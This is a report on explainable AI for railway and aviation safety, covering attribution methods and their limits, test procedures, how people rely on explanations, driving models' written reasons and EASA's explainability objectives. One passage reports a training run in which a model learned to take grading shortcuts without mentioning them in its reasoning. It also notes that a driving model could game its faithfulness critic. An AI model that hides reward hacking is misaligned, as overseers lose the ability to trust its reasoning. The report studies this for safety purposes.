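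The time-series ranking is the best supported, with RISE first and LIME second on all three measures, though only for bird outlines. The tabular result confirms that the gradient describes small changes well. No method came close to a perfect score on images or time series, even with clean artificial data and an answer key taken from the model itself. A railway can't use the tabular results to choose a method for its camera, because the gradient was nearly perfect on tabular data but its AUC on images was no better than guessing.

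### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can't reliably show how a model would respond to a change in one part of the input. The theorem applies to these methods because they are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output at the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each part, each part's score depends only on its own function.

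There are also two assumptions. The first is that the inputs vary continuously around the case in question, with some of the baseline lying further from it. The second is that the type of model can combine any behaviour near that case with simple bends elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do.

A points monitor with a single reading shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the baseline is 0, today's reading is 1, and two models both output 0 at the baseline and 0.9 today. Model A's output rises steadily between the two, while model B's peaks at a reading of 0.8 and is already falling at 1. A complete method must attribute the whole difference in output to the single reading, so it gives that reading a score of 0.9 in both models. A slightly lower current would reduce the alarm score in A but raise it in B, and an engineer couldn't tell which from the explanations because they are identical.

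The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any rule that draws a conclusion from the score alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the rule correctly reports an effect, and specificity is how often it correctly reports no effect. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. A rule with a sensitivity of 80% has a false-alarm rate of at least 80% for some model, which is no better than guessing.

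This is a worst-case result, so the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. They tested how well the scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. The image tests changed single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about explanations that score whole patches or objects.

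The theorem does not rule out every approach. The plain gradient can always distinguish a model that responds to a small enough change from one that doesn't. Most methods describe linear models correctly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, but also shows that scoring features in groups can succeed where scoring them separately fails.

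The most direct option is to skip the attribution and run the model many times with the part changed. If the output can't change faster than L times the input, n random trials within a range δ detect an effect larger than ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the effect of a single feature 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten pixels, about 20,000 runs give a detection rate of over 90%. At 33 milliseconds per run, this would take 11 minutes for the obstacle camera, which is acceptable in an investigation but too slow to use on a moving train. The calculation also requires a limit on how steeply the output can change, which a developer may not know for a large network.

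Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem about a different weakness. They showed that eight common methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, fit a simple model to the complicated one within some neighbourhood of altered inputs. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't work this way, so the result doesn't cover them.

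Take the curve x² and explain it at x = 1 with the straight line that touches it there. Between 0.9 and 1.1 the line is never wrong by more than 0.01, but at x = 3 it is wrong by 4. A different line could do better overall, but even the best one for the whole range from 0 to 3 is wrong by 1.125 somewhere. In general, if an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least

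d(f, G) = the largest error, over all inputs, of the best simple model in G

where f is the model and G is the set of simple models allowed as explanations. If f is itself in G, then d is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. Otherwise, no explanation is best everywhere, and an engineer has to decide which changes to the input matter before choosing a method.

Han and colleagues recommend methods that exactly recover the model being explained when that model is simple. By this standard, the gradient, SmoothGrad and a modified version of integrated gradients suit continuous readings, while LIME, KernelSHAP and single removal suit yes-or-no columns. None of the eight methods suits columns with several separate values, such as a count of past faults. This advice assumes that the engineer wants the model's weights. If the engineer instead wants to know how much each reading contributed compared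 with a healthy machine, it is more useful to multiply each weight by the difference between that reading and the healthy machine's.

### A test procedure for each data type

Before testing, the engineer should write down what the explanation is for and what comparison it should make. "Why did the alarm sound today?" is too vague to test without a comparison, such as with last Tuesday's movement. Dembinsky and colleagues advise using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings, and comparing the results with those of naive or random explanations.

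They also distinguish tests of a method in general, such as randomising the model's weights, from tests of a particular explanation. A method that has passed the general tests can still give a bad explanation of a particular alarm.

For the obstacle camera:

1. Randomise all the detector's weights and reject any method whose heatmaps barely change, using scenes with several objects.
2. Train a copy of the detector with a planted shortcut, and check that the heatmaps highlight it in the copy but not in the original.
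3. Run the deletion and insertion tests on patches, measuring the confidence for the box in question. Use two replacements, such as blur and inpainting, and include random heatmaps and an edge detector for comparison.
4. For a frame that matters, such as one from an accident, edit the scene directly. If the heatmap highlights a branch, remove the branch, then remove an equally large piece of empty track from the original and compare the effects.

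Engineers can establish the correct explanation more reliably for the points monitor than for a photograph. They can take a recording of a healthy movement and raise the current between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds to imitate friction. If the alarm now sounds, that second must be the reason, because nothing else in the recording has changed. An explanation that uses another healthy recording as its baseline should still give most of the score to that second. Repeating this with faults of other sizes and at other times produces test cases much more like the real signals than bird outlines are.

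The engineer can then run the deletion test on real alarms, replacing whole windows with the same windows from a healthy movement and comparing the result with that of replacing random windows of equal length. For vibration, frequencies are better units than windows. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) extends deletion and insertion to wavelets, short waves that capture both time and frequency. Finally, the engineer can repeat the explanation with realistic sensor noise, though a changed explanation may reflect a real change in the model's behaviour.

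For the maintenance table, direct testing takes so little compute that the engineer can do it first. Trying 100 values in each of 30 columns takes 3,000 runs, and trying ten values of each column in all 435 pairs takes another 43,500. The results show how this component's score responds to changes in one or two columns. The engineer can then compare the attribution with these results, looking especially for columns that have an attribution near zero but can move the component off the urgent list when changed.

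The engineer should also retrain the model several times on different samples of the records. If age and mileage keep swapping places in the ranking, the explanation should show them as a tie or score them as a group. In the deletion test, the engineer should compare against random choices from the columns that affect the output, not from all columns.

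## Matching the type of explanation to the user and the task

An explanation can do well in every faithfulness test and still not help the person who reads it. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments in which people worked with heatmaps of images. The heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference and sometimes made it worse. Automated quality scores typically didn't match the heatmaps' effect on people's performance.

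The choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little effect, but the task mattered. Heatmaps helped more often in experiments where people had to work out something about the model, such as what it would answer or whether it was biased, and they helped mostly when the model was wrong. They helped less often in experiments where people used the model to decide what an image showed. Those benefits appeared mostly when the model was right, so they are of little use to someone who has to catch its mistakes.

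A developer asks questions about the model, while a driver or a maintenance engineer has to make decisions about the track or the component. The table lists the type of explanation that seems to fit each task and data type best.

| Task | Camera images | Sensor signals | Tables of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults during development | Heatmaps grouped over the whole training set, and searches for concepts | Scores by window or frequency, compared with what physics predicts | Interventional Shapley values over all records, or a readable model |
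| Diagnosing a component | Outline of the suspected defect, beside a picture of a sound part | Today's signal drawn over a healthy one from the same machine, with scored windows | Shapley values for groups of related columns, and a counterfactual |
| Acting on an alert in seconds | Box around the object, with its distance | Name of the fault and the abnormal stretch | The rule or record that triggered the alert |
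| Reconstructing an accident | Rerun of the recorded frames with objects edited out | Rerun with windows or whole sensors replaced | Rerun with columns changed, and the values that guarantee the output |

### Finding faults during development

A developer has days or weeks, and wants to find faults that affect many outputs. Global explanations can help with this, but they can hide a serious fault that affects few cases. Suppose the supplier column moves the inspection score by 0.5 for one component in 100 and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.005, so it ranks below a harmless column that moves every score by 0.02. A local explanation would show the problem, but only if the developer happened to look at one of the affected components. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) also warns that global scores are often coarse and can miss interactions.

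Calculating local explanations for a whole dataset and then grouping them avoids most of this problem, but it takes a lot of computing. D-RISE needed 70 seconds per picture for one detector, so explaining 10,000 training pictures at that rate would take about eight days on one machine. A developer can wait that long or use more machines.

The explanations have to be faithful, because false ones can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 thesis on explaining large vision models, describes an experiment with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants trained on only five images, then predicted a classifier's output on seven new ones. During training, some saw real explanation heatmaps, some saw none, and some saw a map of whatever stood out visually in the picture, regardless of the classifier. Those shown the irrelevant maps made worse predictions than those shown no maps.

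Heatmaps may be of little help in flagging individual errors automatically. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 303,768 decisions from each of two X-ray models, at the hospital that supplied the training data and at two others. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, and added this measure to an error detector that already used the model's confidence. This raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011. For one model, the link between a well-placed heatmap and a correct answer reversed between hospitals. A railway that distrusted its obstacle camera whenever the heatmap missed the track could have the same problem on a new line.

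People who audit a detector may also judge it on something other than its assigned task. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants image sequences in which red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had added the highlights by hand and left some people out. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants rated 48 sequences. They learned from an instruction video that the AI could only detect people, not judge danger. Yet across the experiments, people's position relative to the tracks affected the ratings more than anything else.

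That is a sensible way to judge a whole train, but it can mislead a developer testing one part of it. A detector that misses people standing safely on a platform may also miss people in the same posture on the track. Developers can guard against this by asking auditors separately whether the detector found everyone and how dangerous each miss was.

### Diagnosing a component in maintenance

A maintenance engineer usually has hours or days to check a model's output, and can inspect the component. For a photograph of a wheel tread, the explanation only has to show where to look, so an outline around the suspected crack is enough. A motor signal is harder to read, so it helps to plot it above a recording of the same machine in good condition. The engineer can then see how the two differ, and a score for each time window shows which differences affected the model's output.

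The display should also show which alternative the explanation rules out. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a dog's fur, which may explain why the model answered "husky" instead of "shih-tzu", but not why it answered "dog" instead of "cat". Similarly, suppose friction raises a points motor's current throughout the steady stretch, while an obstacle raises it only near the end. The display should highlight the whole stretch to explain why the model answered "friction" instead of "healthy", but only the early part to explain why it answered "friction" instead of "obstacle".

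Engineers may find sentences and familiar diagrams easier to understand than charts of scores. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* picks the five features that appear most often along the model's decision path and puts them into sentence templates on a dashboard. *Bridging the Gap* (Amin, 2026) turns charts of Shapley values into text and into marks on a pump curve, a graph that pump engineers already use.

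An explanation written as a sentence can leave out information that the engineer needs. "The main reasons are high vibration and high temperature" could describe scores of 0.50 and 0.05, or of 0.30 and 0.29. In the first case it makes sense to start with vibration, but in the second the engineer should look at both. The sentence should therefore include the scores and name the baseline, such as "compared with this machine last month".

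Amin checked the explanations against established principles and engineering knowledge. This can catch absurd results, but it mostly tests plausibility, so it could lead to rejecting an accurate explanation that showed the model relied on a faulty sensor. It also doesn't measure whether the explanations help engineers repair the right part more often. Few trials have measured this with maintenance staff, so most of the evidence on how people use explanations comes from other fields.

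Doctors face a similar choice between detail and speed. The physicians interviewed for *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Tomasson and Westerkull, 2026) wanted concise, intuitive explanations that fitted into their existing work. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a tool for sleep-sensor signals that lets users choose between brief, medium and detailed explanations, each with its own threshold.

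Hiding contributions below a threshold can mislead when many small ones add up. Suppose ten windows of a signal score 0.04 each and one scores 0.10. With a threshold of 0.05, the engineer sees only the window that scored 0.10, although the ten hidden ones contributed four times as much in total. Adding the line "other parts of the signal: 0.40" would solve this without making the display much longer.

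Scoring larger patterns can also shorten an explanation. *C-SHAP for time series* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for concepts, defined as high-level patterns in the signal, and applies the method to predictive maintenance. A pattern such as "the current rises slowly throughout the movement" is easier to use than a score for each tenth of a second, provided the available patterns include the one that the model used.

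### Acting on an alert in seconds

A train at 160 km/h travels 44 metres every second, so it would cover 3.1 kilometres in the 70 seconds that D-RISE takes to explain one image. Grad-CAM is fast enough, but the driver would also need time to read the heatmap, and the train would travel another 89 metres during two seconds of reading.

A driver in this position needs to check the alert rather than the model. A box around the person and a distance are enough, and the detector has already calculated the box. A dispatcher with a train approaching the points mainly needs to know that the motor stopped before the final peak, so the points may not have locked. The engineer can study the rest of the explanation later.

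Air traffic controllers work under similar pressure, with table-like data that lists each aircraft's position, height and speed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) notes that controllers need explanations that are accurate and quick to produce.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers comment aloud as they watched two programs, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Both displays marked the "relevant" aircraft, those that limit what another aircraft can safely do, and Falcon's also showed complete plans.

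Marking the relevant aircraft was enough to reveal some mistakes. Hawk had marked one aircraft because a faster one behind it was catching up, but the speed difference was only 12 knots. Closing a gap of 5 nautical miles at that rate takes 25 minutes, and the controllers judged Hawk too cautious. They saw advantages in Falcon's complete plans, but one comment was that "it is a lot to interpret".

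These findings are preliminary and do not include a participant count or measurements of speed or accuracy. The controllers were also watching the traffic rather than directing it, and neither program is a neural network. The study still gives some support for designing urgent alerts to mark the few objects that matter and leave the full plan for later.

Even a quick explanation can increase over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both over-reliance and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, using photographs, a table of specifications and advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases.

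Half the participants also saw written explanations of the advice. They followed correct advice in 74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% for those without explanations. They rejected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people agree with the AI somewhat more often, but there was no sign that they helped people recognise its mistakes.

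In a second comparison, half the participants saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. This raised agreement with correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Behaviour changed only when the two verdicts matched, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that matching verdicts were no more likely to be right. On a real train, a match between camera and lidar may be better evidence, but heavy snow could cause errors in both.

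Accuracy rose in both comparisons because the advice was usually right. If it had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, showing the separate verdicts would have lowered their accuracy from 55.9% to 55.3%. This matters for obstacle alarms, many of which may be false because real obstacles are rare. The participants also had no expert knowledge and spent at least 20 seconds on each car, so the effects may differ in size for drivers. Even the best group was right only 66.9% of the time, while always following the AI would have given 75%.

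Wrong explanations can also make people rely too little on a system that is working well. In a simulated driving study with 232 people, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) found that errors in a self-driving car's explanations made people less comfortable relying on it, less confident in its driving and less willing to let it drive. Someone could therefore take control from a car that was driving safely, just because its explanation was wrong.

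### Reconstructing an accident

An investigator has months and can rerun the model thousands of times, so computing time hardly matters and faithfulness matters most. The best evidence comes from direct experiments on the recorded input. If the train failed to brake for a person, the investigator can remove the shadow across the person's legs and rerun the model to see whether it now detects the person. For a points alarm, the investigator can replace one window or one sensor at a time. For a table, the investigator can find a set of entries whose values are enough to guarantee the output.

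None of this works unless the system recorded exactly what the model received. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, has its own requirements for such recording. Compressed video may not be enough, because even a small change in how software processes images can alter what a model detects, as in the factory example from Kauffmann and colleagues. Uncompressed colour video from a 2-megapixel camera at 30 frames per second takes about 180 megabytes per second, or 108 gigabytes for ten minutes, so a recorder could reasonably keep the last few minutes and overwrite the rest.

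The investigator also needs the same version of the model and, if its outputs are partly random, the random seed. A stored heatmap can't replace these records, because it covers only the question its designers chose before the accident.

Some systems can record their decisions step by step. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, a program that records each conflict between aircraft, the strategy it chose and the resulting changes to its plan. Controllers can move back and forth through this record after an exercise. The record is readable because Mallard chooses from a list of named strategies. An ordinary neural network has no such list, so its designers can record its internal numbers but not a readable sequence of choices.

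### Written reasons from driving models

A vision-language-action model for driving takes in camera images, generates a short explanation of what the car will do and why, and then outputs a path. The explanation is much easier to read than a heatmap, but it might have little influence on the path, or the path might not match it.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the text, for example by changing "left" to "right", and measured how much more the path moved than after a harmless rewording. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

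In two models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path on average only 3.26% as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless symbols moved the path 15.65% as far. These models seem to need some text, but its meaning has little effect. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning, with effects of 14% to 19%.

The texts did change with the scene. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model's text gave as the reason, the new text no longer mentioned that object. But the path didn't always match the new text.

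AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 unedited scenes on one dataset, while Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, about as often as a coin toss would. Part of Alpamayo-1.5's poor result may come from the measurement, which used the end of the path. A car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane may end up slightly to the right of where it began.

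Changing the meaning of AutoVLA's text barely changed the path, so the model's good result doesn't make the text a faithful explanation. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path. A passenger could use the text to predict where the car will go, but an accident investigator shouldn't treat it as evidence of why the car went there.

One possible remedy is to train for faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a driving model for an accurate path, correctly formatted text and a high faithfulness score from a separate critic model. The driving model could learn to get high scores from the critic without becoming more faithful.

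A case at Google, which didn't involve a driving model, shows how training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts (ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly) in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

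According to Google's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this was a small run and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. Anyone who trains a driving model to write better reasons should therefore test it with edits and scenes that were not used in the reward.

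Writing out a reason also takes time. If a model needs 20 milliseconds for each token (a word or part of a word), a 40-token reason takes 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces the sentences with two to six tokens that stand for driving intentions. This is faster, but so few tokens can convey much less of the reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such alternatives, lists readability, delay and the link to the car's action among their differences.

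Control rooms could also use language models, for example to turn sensor data and incident reports into recommendations. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 127 reports of such uses. Of these, 97 described tests offline or in simulation, one described a limited live pilot, and none documented sustained routine use. We therefore have very little experience of how operators respond to such recommendations in real operation.

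### Turning everything into pictures

Some researchers convert every input into a picture instead of matching explanations to data types. A program scales each table entry or sensor reading to a common range and draws it as a coloured cell in a grid. An image model makes the prediction, and a method such as Grad-CAM highlights the important cells. The program then lays the highlights over the original values, so an operator can see which quantities mattered and what they were.

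This approach helps a company with many kinds of data because its engineers need to maintain only one family of models and one explanation method, and its operators need to learn only one display. The image model can also find patterns across several sensors and moments at once. The approach has achieved competitive accuracy in factory quality control and predictive maintenance.

The conversion can also create patterns that aren't in the data. Convolutional networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, which in a photograph usually show parts of the same thing. In a maintenance table, "age" may sit beside "supplier" only because someone typed the columns in that order. Reordering the columns changes the picture, and may change the model and the heatmap. Grad-CAM's smoothing can also spread a high score for "supplier" into "age", even if the model didn't use age.

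The main problem with signals is resolution. A four-second points movement recorded 1,000 times a second contains 4,000 readings, so each column of pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide has to represent about 18 of them. Each cell in a Grad-CAM heatmap with 14 columns covers about 0.29 seconds, which may be enough to find friction in the steady stretch but not a brief electrical fault. The problem is much worse for vibration, because 56 pixels per second can't show impacts that occur 108 times a second. Drawing the frequencies instead of the waveform avoids this, but someone then has to choose a suitable conversion for each kind of signal, which makes the method less simple.

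Choosing a baseline doesn't become any simpler either. If black stands for the lowest value, painting the "past faults" cell black sets it to zero instead of removing it, so the input describes an unusually reliable component. Blurring the picture mixes each column with its neighbours, so the model might receive a value halfway between an age and a supplier code.

The approach therefore suits data with a meaningful order, such as readings from several sensors over time, better than an ordinary table. To check whether it works on a table, a developer can shuffle the columns, retrain the model and compare the explanations. If the columns ranked most important change more than they do after retraining with the original order, the explanations depend partly on how the columns are arranged in the picture.

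## What certification rules and standards ask of explanations

For ordinary aircraft software, engineers write requirements and programmers write code to meet them. Approval depends on a reviewer being able to trace any part of the code back to the requirement behind it. The standards include ARP4754A for aircraft systems and DO-178C for software. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that these standards were written when machine learning was less mature.

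A neural network breaks the links to requirements because training sets its parameters, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, lists this among the gaps in current certification. An explanation of what the network responds to could partly restore the links.

A requirement to explain AI decisions may come from a law, a standard or a draft. Companies must obey laws, but they can choose whether to follow a standard unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Drafts are not binding, though a company designing a product for approval in five years would be unwise to ignore them.

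### Two audiences for an explanation

The EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning in March 2024. It is guidance, not law, but EASA can refer to it when a company applies for approval. The paper has 19 objectives on explainability, EXP-01 to EXP-19. They don't apply to trains, but the three models on the imaginary railway can show what they would involve.

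EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. The right detail and timing depend on the audience. For developers, certifiers and accident investigators, EASA asks for "development & post-ops" explainability, which gives a detailed view inside the system. For pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, it asks for "operational" explainability, which gives information suited to the task at hand.

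A maintenance engineer who uses a model to find worn parts is an end user, but one who has to find a fault in the AI system itself needs a technical explanation.

### Needs and methods: EXP-01 to EXP-03

Under EXP-01, the applicant (the company seeking approval) lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise. Under EXP-02, it works out what they need. EASA expects these needs to include at least a stronger link between input and output, detection of any bias left in the trained model, and the absence of unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents methods that meet those needs, either for the model as a whole or for single outputs.

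EASA takes its example methods from *CoDANN II*, its joint report with Daedalean, a company that develops camera-based landing guidance. The examples for explaining the whole model are pictures of a network's filters (its small pattern detectors), inputs made by generative methods, and the inputs that most strongly activate part of the network. The examples for explaining single outputs are local approximation, pictures of the network's activations, and saliency maps (heatmaps). EASA describes this material as illustrative and says it applies particularly to "computer vision types of applications using CNNs" (convolutional neural networks).

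EXP-03 doesn't restrict the choice of method, so an applicant could propose scores by frequency for a vibration signal or Shapley values for a table. But it would have no example from EASA to follow, and the image methods don't all transfer well:

- A filter in a network that reads motor current is a short piece of waveform. An engineer can calculate which frequencies it picks out. A tree ensemble has no filters to look at.
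- Anyone can see that 30 pictures all contain a wheel. Only a specialist could say what 30 windows of vibration have in common.
- A generative method applied to a maintenance table may produce an impossible record, as a counterfactual search can.
- Local approximation, the approach behind LIME, does work on tables.

EXP-03 also doesn't require the applicant to justify a baseline or report which version of Shapley values it used, although these choices can change which column ranks first.

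Aviation also needs guidance on other data types. The use cases in the *Concept Paper* include predicting how fast aircraft climb and descend, and timing corrosion inspections based on how an aircraft has been used. The second is similar to the railway's inspection list. But "computer vision" is the most common label on Waller's chart of aviation uses in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, where it appears five times.

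### Confidence and monitoring: EXP-04 to EXP-08

EXP-04 requires the system to indicate how confident it is in its output. A confidence level isn't an explanation in the usual sense, since a detector can report 97% confidence that the track is clear without showing why.

The system must also monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain (EXP-05), its outputs stay within specified performance limits (EXP-06) and its confidence stays high enough (EXP-07). It must record the results (EXP-08).

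For EXP-05, EASA wants the system to check both the range and the distribution of its inputs. The same wording applies to every data type, but the work involved differs. Every pixel in an ordinary digital image has a value from 0 to 255, whether the scene is in thick fog or sunshine, so checking each pixel's range is useless. The applicant has to describe the domain using properties such as brightness and visibility, then build something to measure them.

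A range check is more useful for a table, because a component age of 400 years is obviously an error. It won't catch values that are possible separately but not together. For the points monitor, every current reading could be within range while the final peak comes two seconds late. So the applicant needs to check combinations in the table and sequences in the signal.

### Recording: EXP-09

EXP-09 requires a means of recording the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA distinguishes three uses of this data. The operator uses it to monitor whether the system is safe in daily use, the applicant to check whether it still behaves as designed, and official investigators to reconstruct accidents. Only accident investigation requires a recorder that can survive a crash.

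The record has to let investigators accurately reconstruct the order of the inputs and outputs. It should also show when communication between the system and its user broke down, which may mean recording voices or images of a workstation. The recorder should start before the AI system or at the same time, and hold its data for long periods without power. The applicant also has to supply the tools to convert the data into a form people can read.

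The amount of data depends heavily on its type. At 8 bytes per number, a maintenance record with 30 columns takes 240 bytes and a points movement with 4,000 readings takes 32 kilobytes, so the maintenance and points systems can easily keep all their data. The obstacle camera produces far too much video to keep it all, and the *Concept Paper* doesn't specify how much the video can be compressed and still count as accurate.

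After a change to the system, the applicant may have to address only some of these nine objectives again. All nine apply again if the model is used for a new application. If the same model is moved to a different computer, only EXP-04 to EXP-09 apply again, so the applicant can keep its list of explanation methods.

### Explanations for the person using the system: EXP-10 to EXP-19

Under EXP-10, the applicant works out what explanation the user needs for each output that matters to a task. EXP-11 requires the explanation to be clear and unambiguous.

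EXP-12 requires an explanation to be relevant, meaning that the user can judge from it whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of information that might help: the goal of the action, the assumptions and context behind the system's training, its reasoning in this case, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-off it made between cost and risk, and the sources of its data. An attribution supplies only the weight of each factor in the reasoning. For the points monitor, it may be just as useful to know that the model compared today's movement with one recorded in summer.

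Under EXP-13, the level of detail in an explanation should suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. Users should be able to adjust the level where the system allows it (EXP-14). EASA recognises that a long explanation distracts from the task, while a very short one may not be understood. It adds that a user who trusts the system might accept less detail. This could work against safety, because people who already follow advice too readily would get the least information to check it with. EASA's objective ET-02 also requires that the system carry no risk of creating over-reliance, so an applicant would have to reconcile the two objectives.

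Under EXP-15, the applicant decides when the explanation should appear, and under EXP-16, the user can request one or ask for more detail. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the aircraft's landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in explaining an output in real time during an emergency, so the explanation can come afterwards. Until then, users have to rely on what they learned in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

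EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that the explanation is valid. This may be the most important of the operational objectives, because an explanation can be clear, brief and well timed but still false. It is also one of the least developed. EASA gives a page of advice on the level of detail, but EXP-17 is a single sentence with no suggested means of compliance. An applicant could submit the results of randomisation and deletion tests, but would have to choose its own thresholds.

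The last two objectives are again about monitoring. Users' training must cover what to do when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside its domain (EXP-18), and users must learn of unsafe conditions in time to act (EXP-19). An applicant could meet these two objectives and EXP-04 to EXP-09, eight of the 19 in total, without explaining any output.

### How the need changes with the AI level

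EASA sorts systems into levels by how authority is divided between the system and its user. The need for operational explanations depends on the level.

| AI level | Example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augments the user's abilities | Display that detects other aircraft | None beyond existing design rules |
| 1B: helps the user decide | Suggested diversion route | Enough to support the user's own decision |
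| 2A: cooperates with the user | Automatic set-up for an approach | Enough to work alongside the system |
| 2B: collaborates with the user | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate over a shared goal |
| 3A: acts alone, but the user can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override it when necessary |
| 3B: acts without supervision | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

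The railway's inspection list would probably be Level 1B, since it helps a person decide what to inspect. The obstacle camera could be almost any level. It would be 1A if it only highlighted objects for a driver, 2A if it could brake under the driver's supervision, and 3B on a train that nobody supervised.

At Level 3B, EASA drops only the requirement for an operational explanation. It expects to require development and post-operations explanations at every level, with the amount depending mainly on how critical the system is.

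The AI level doesn't show how dangerous a failure would be. EASA notes that even a Level 1A system can be safety-critical. A display that fails to show another aircraft could contribute to a collision, even though the pilot makes every decision.

### When the black box stays closed

EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" enough to fully meet its objectives for explainability or for the training process. In that case, they may reduce the remaining risk in another way. For example, a monitor can check the model's output and hand over to a conventional backup system when something looks wrong. Such a monitor resembles the rule-based checker CLEARSY proposed for railway track. These measures can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment itself.

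Explaining a model's decisions well does not qualify it for the most critical functions. Aircraft equipment has development assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled examples at level C or below, and models trained without labels only at level D.

Besides explanations, EASA expects evidence about the training data, limits on how much worse the model could perform on new data, and checks that its behaviour is stable. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that tests alone can't provide this, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. It describes Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of early neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Those networks took only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed. A similar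 proof is much harder for a network that takes camera images, partly because nobody can define "a person on the track" in terms of pixels.

### From guidance to rules

EASA began to turn the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The consultation was open for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. EASA's terms of reference list rules on pilots, air traffic controllers and aerodromes among those affected.

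The main change for explanations is in legal status. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal keeps explainability as a requirement and matches the required assurance to the system's authority and effect on safety. The proposal also limits how critical AI systems can be at first and rules out learning during operation, so an explanation won't go out of date because the model has changed itself in service. Waller's slides show one change in content, which moves the duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI system from the ethics objectives to the explainability objectives.

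Pilots' representatives want stricter rules. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This would exclude most neural networks if "understand" means following the whole calculation. EASA's approach would allow some of them, with a backup system to cover the remaining risk.

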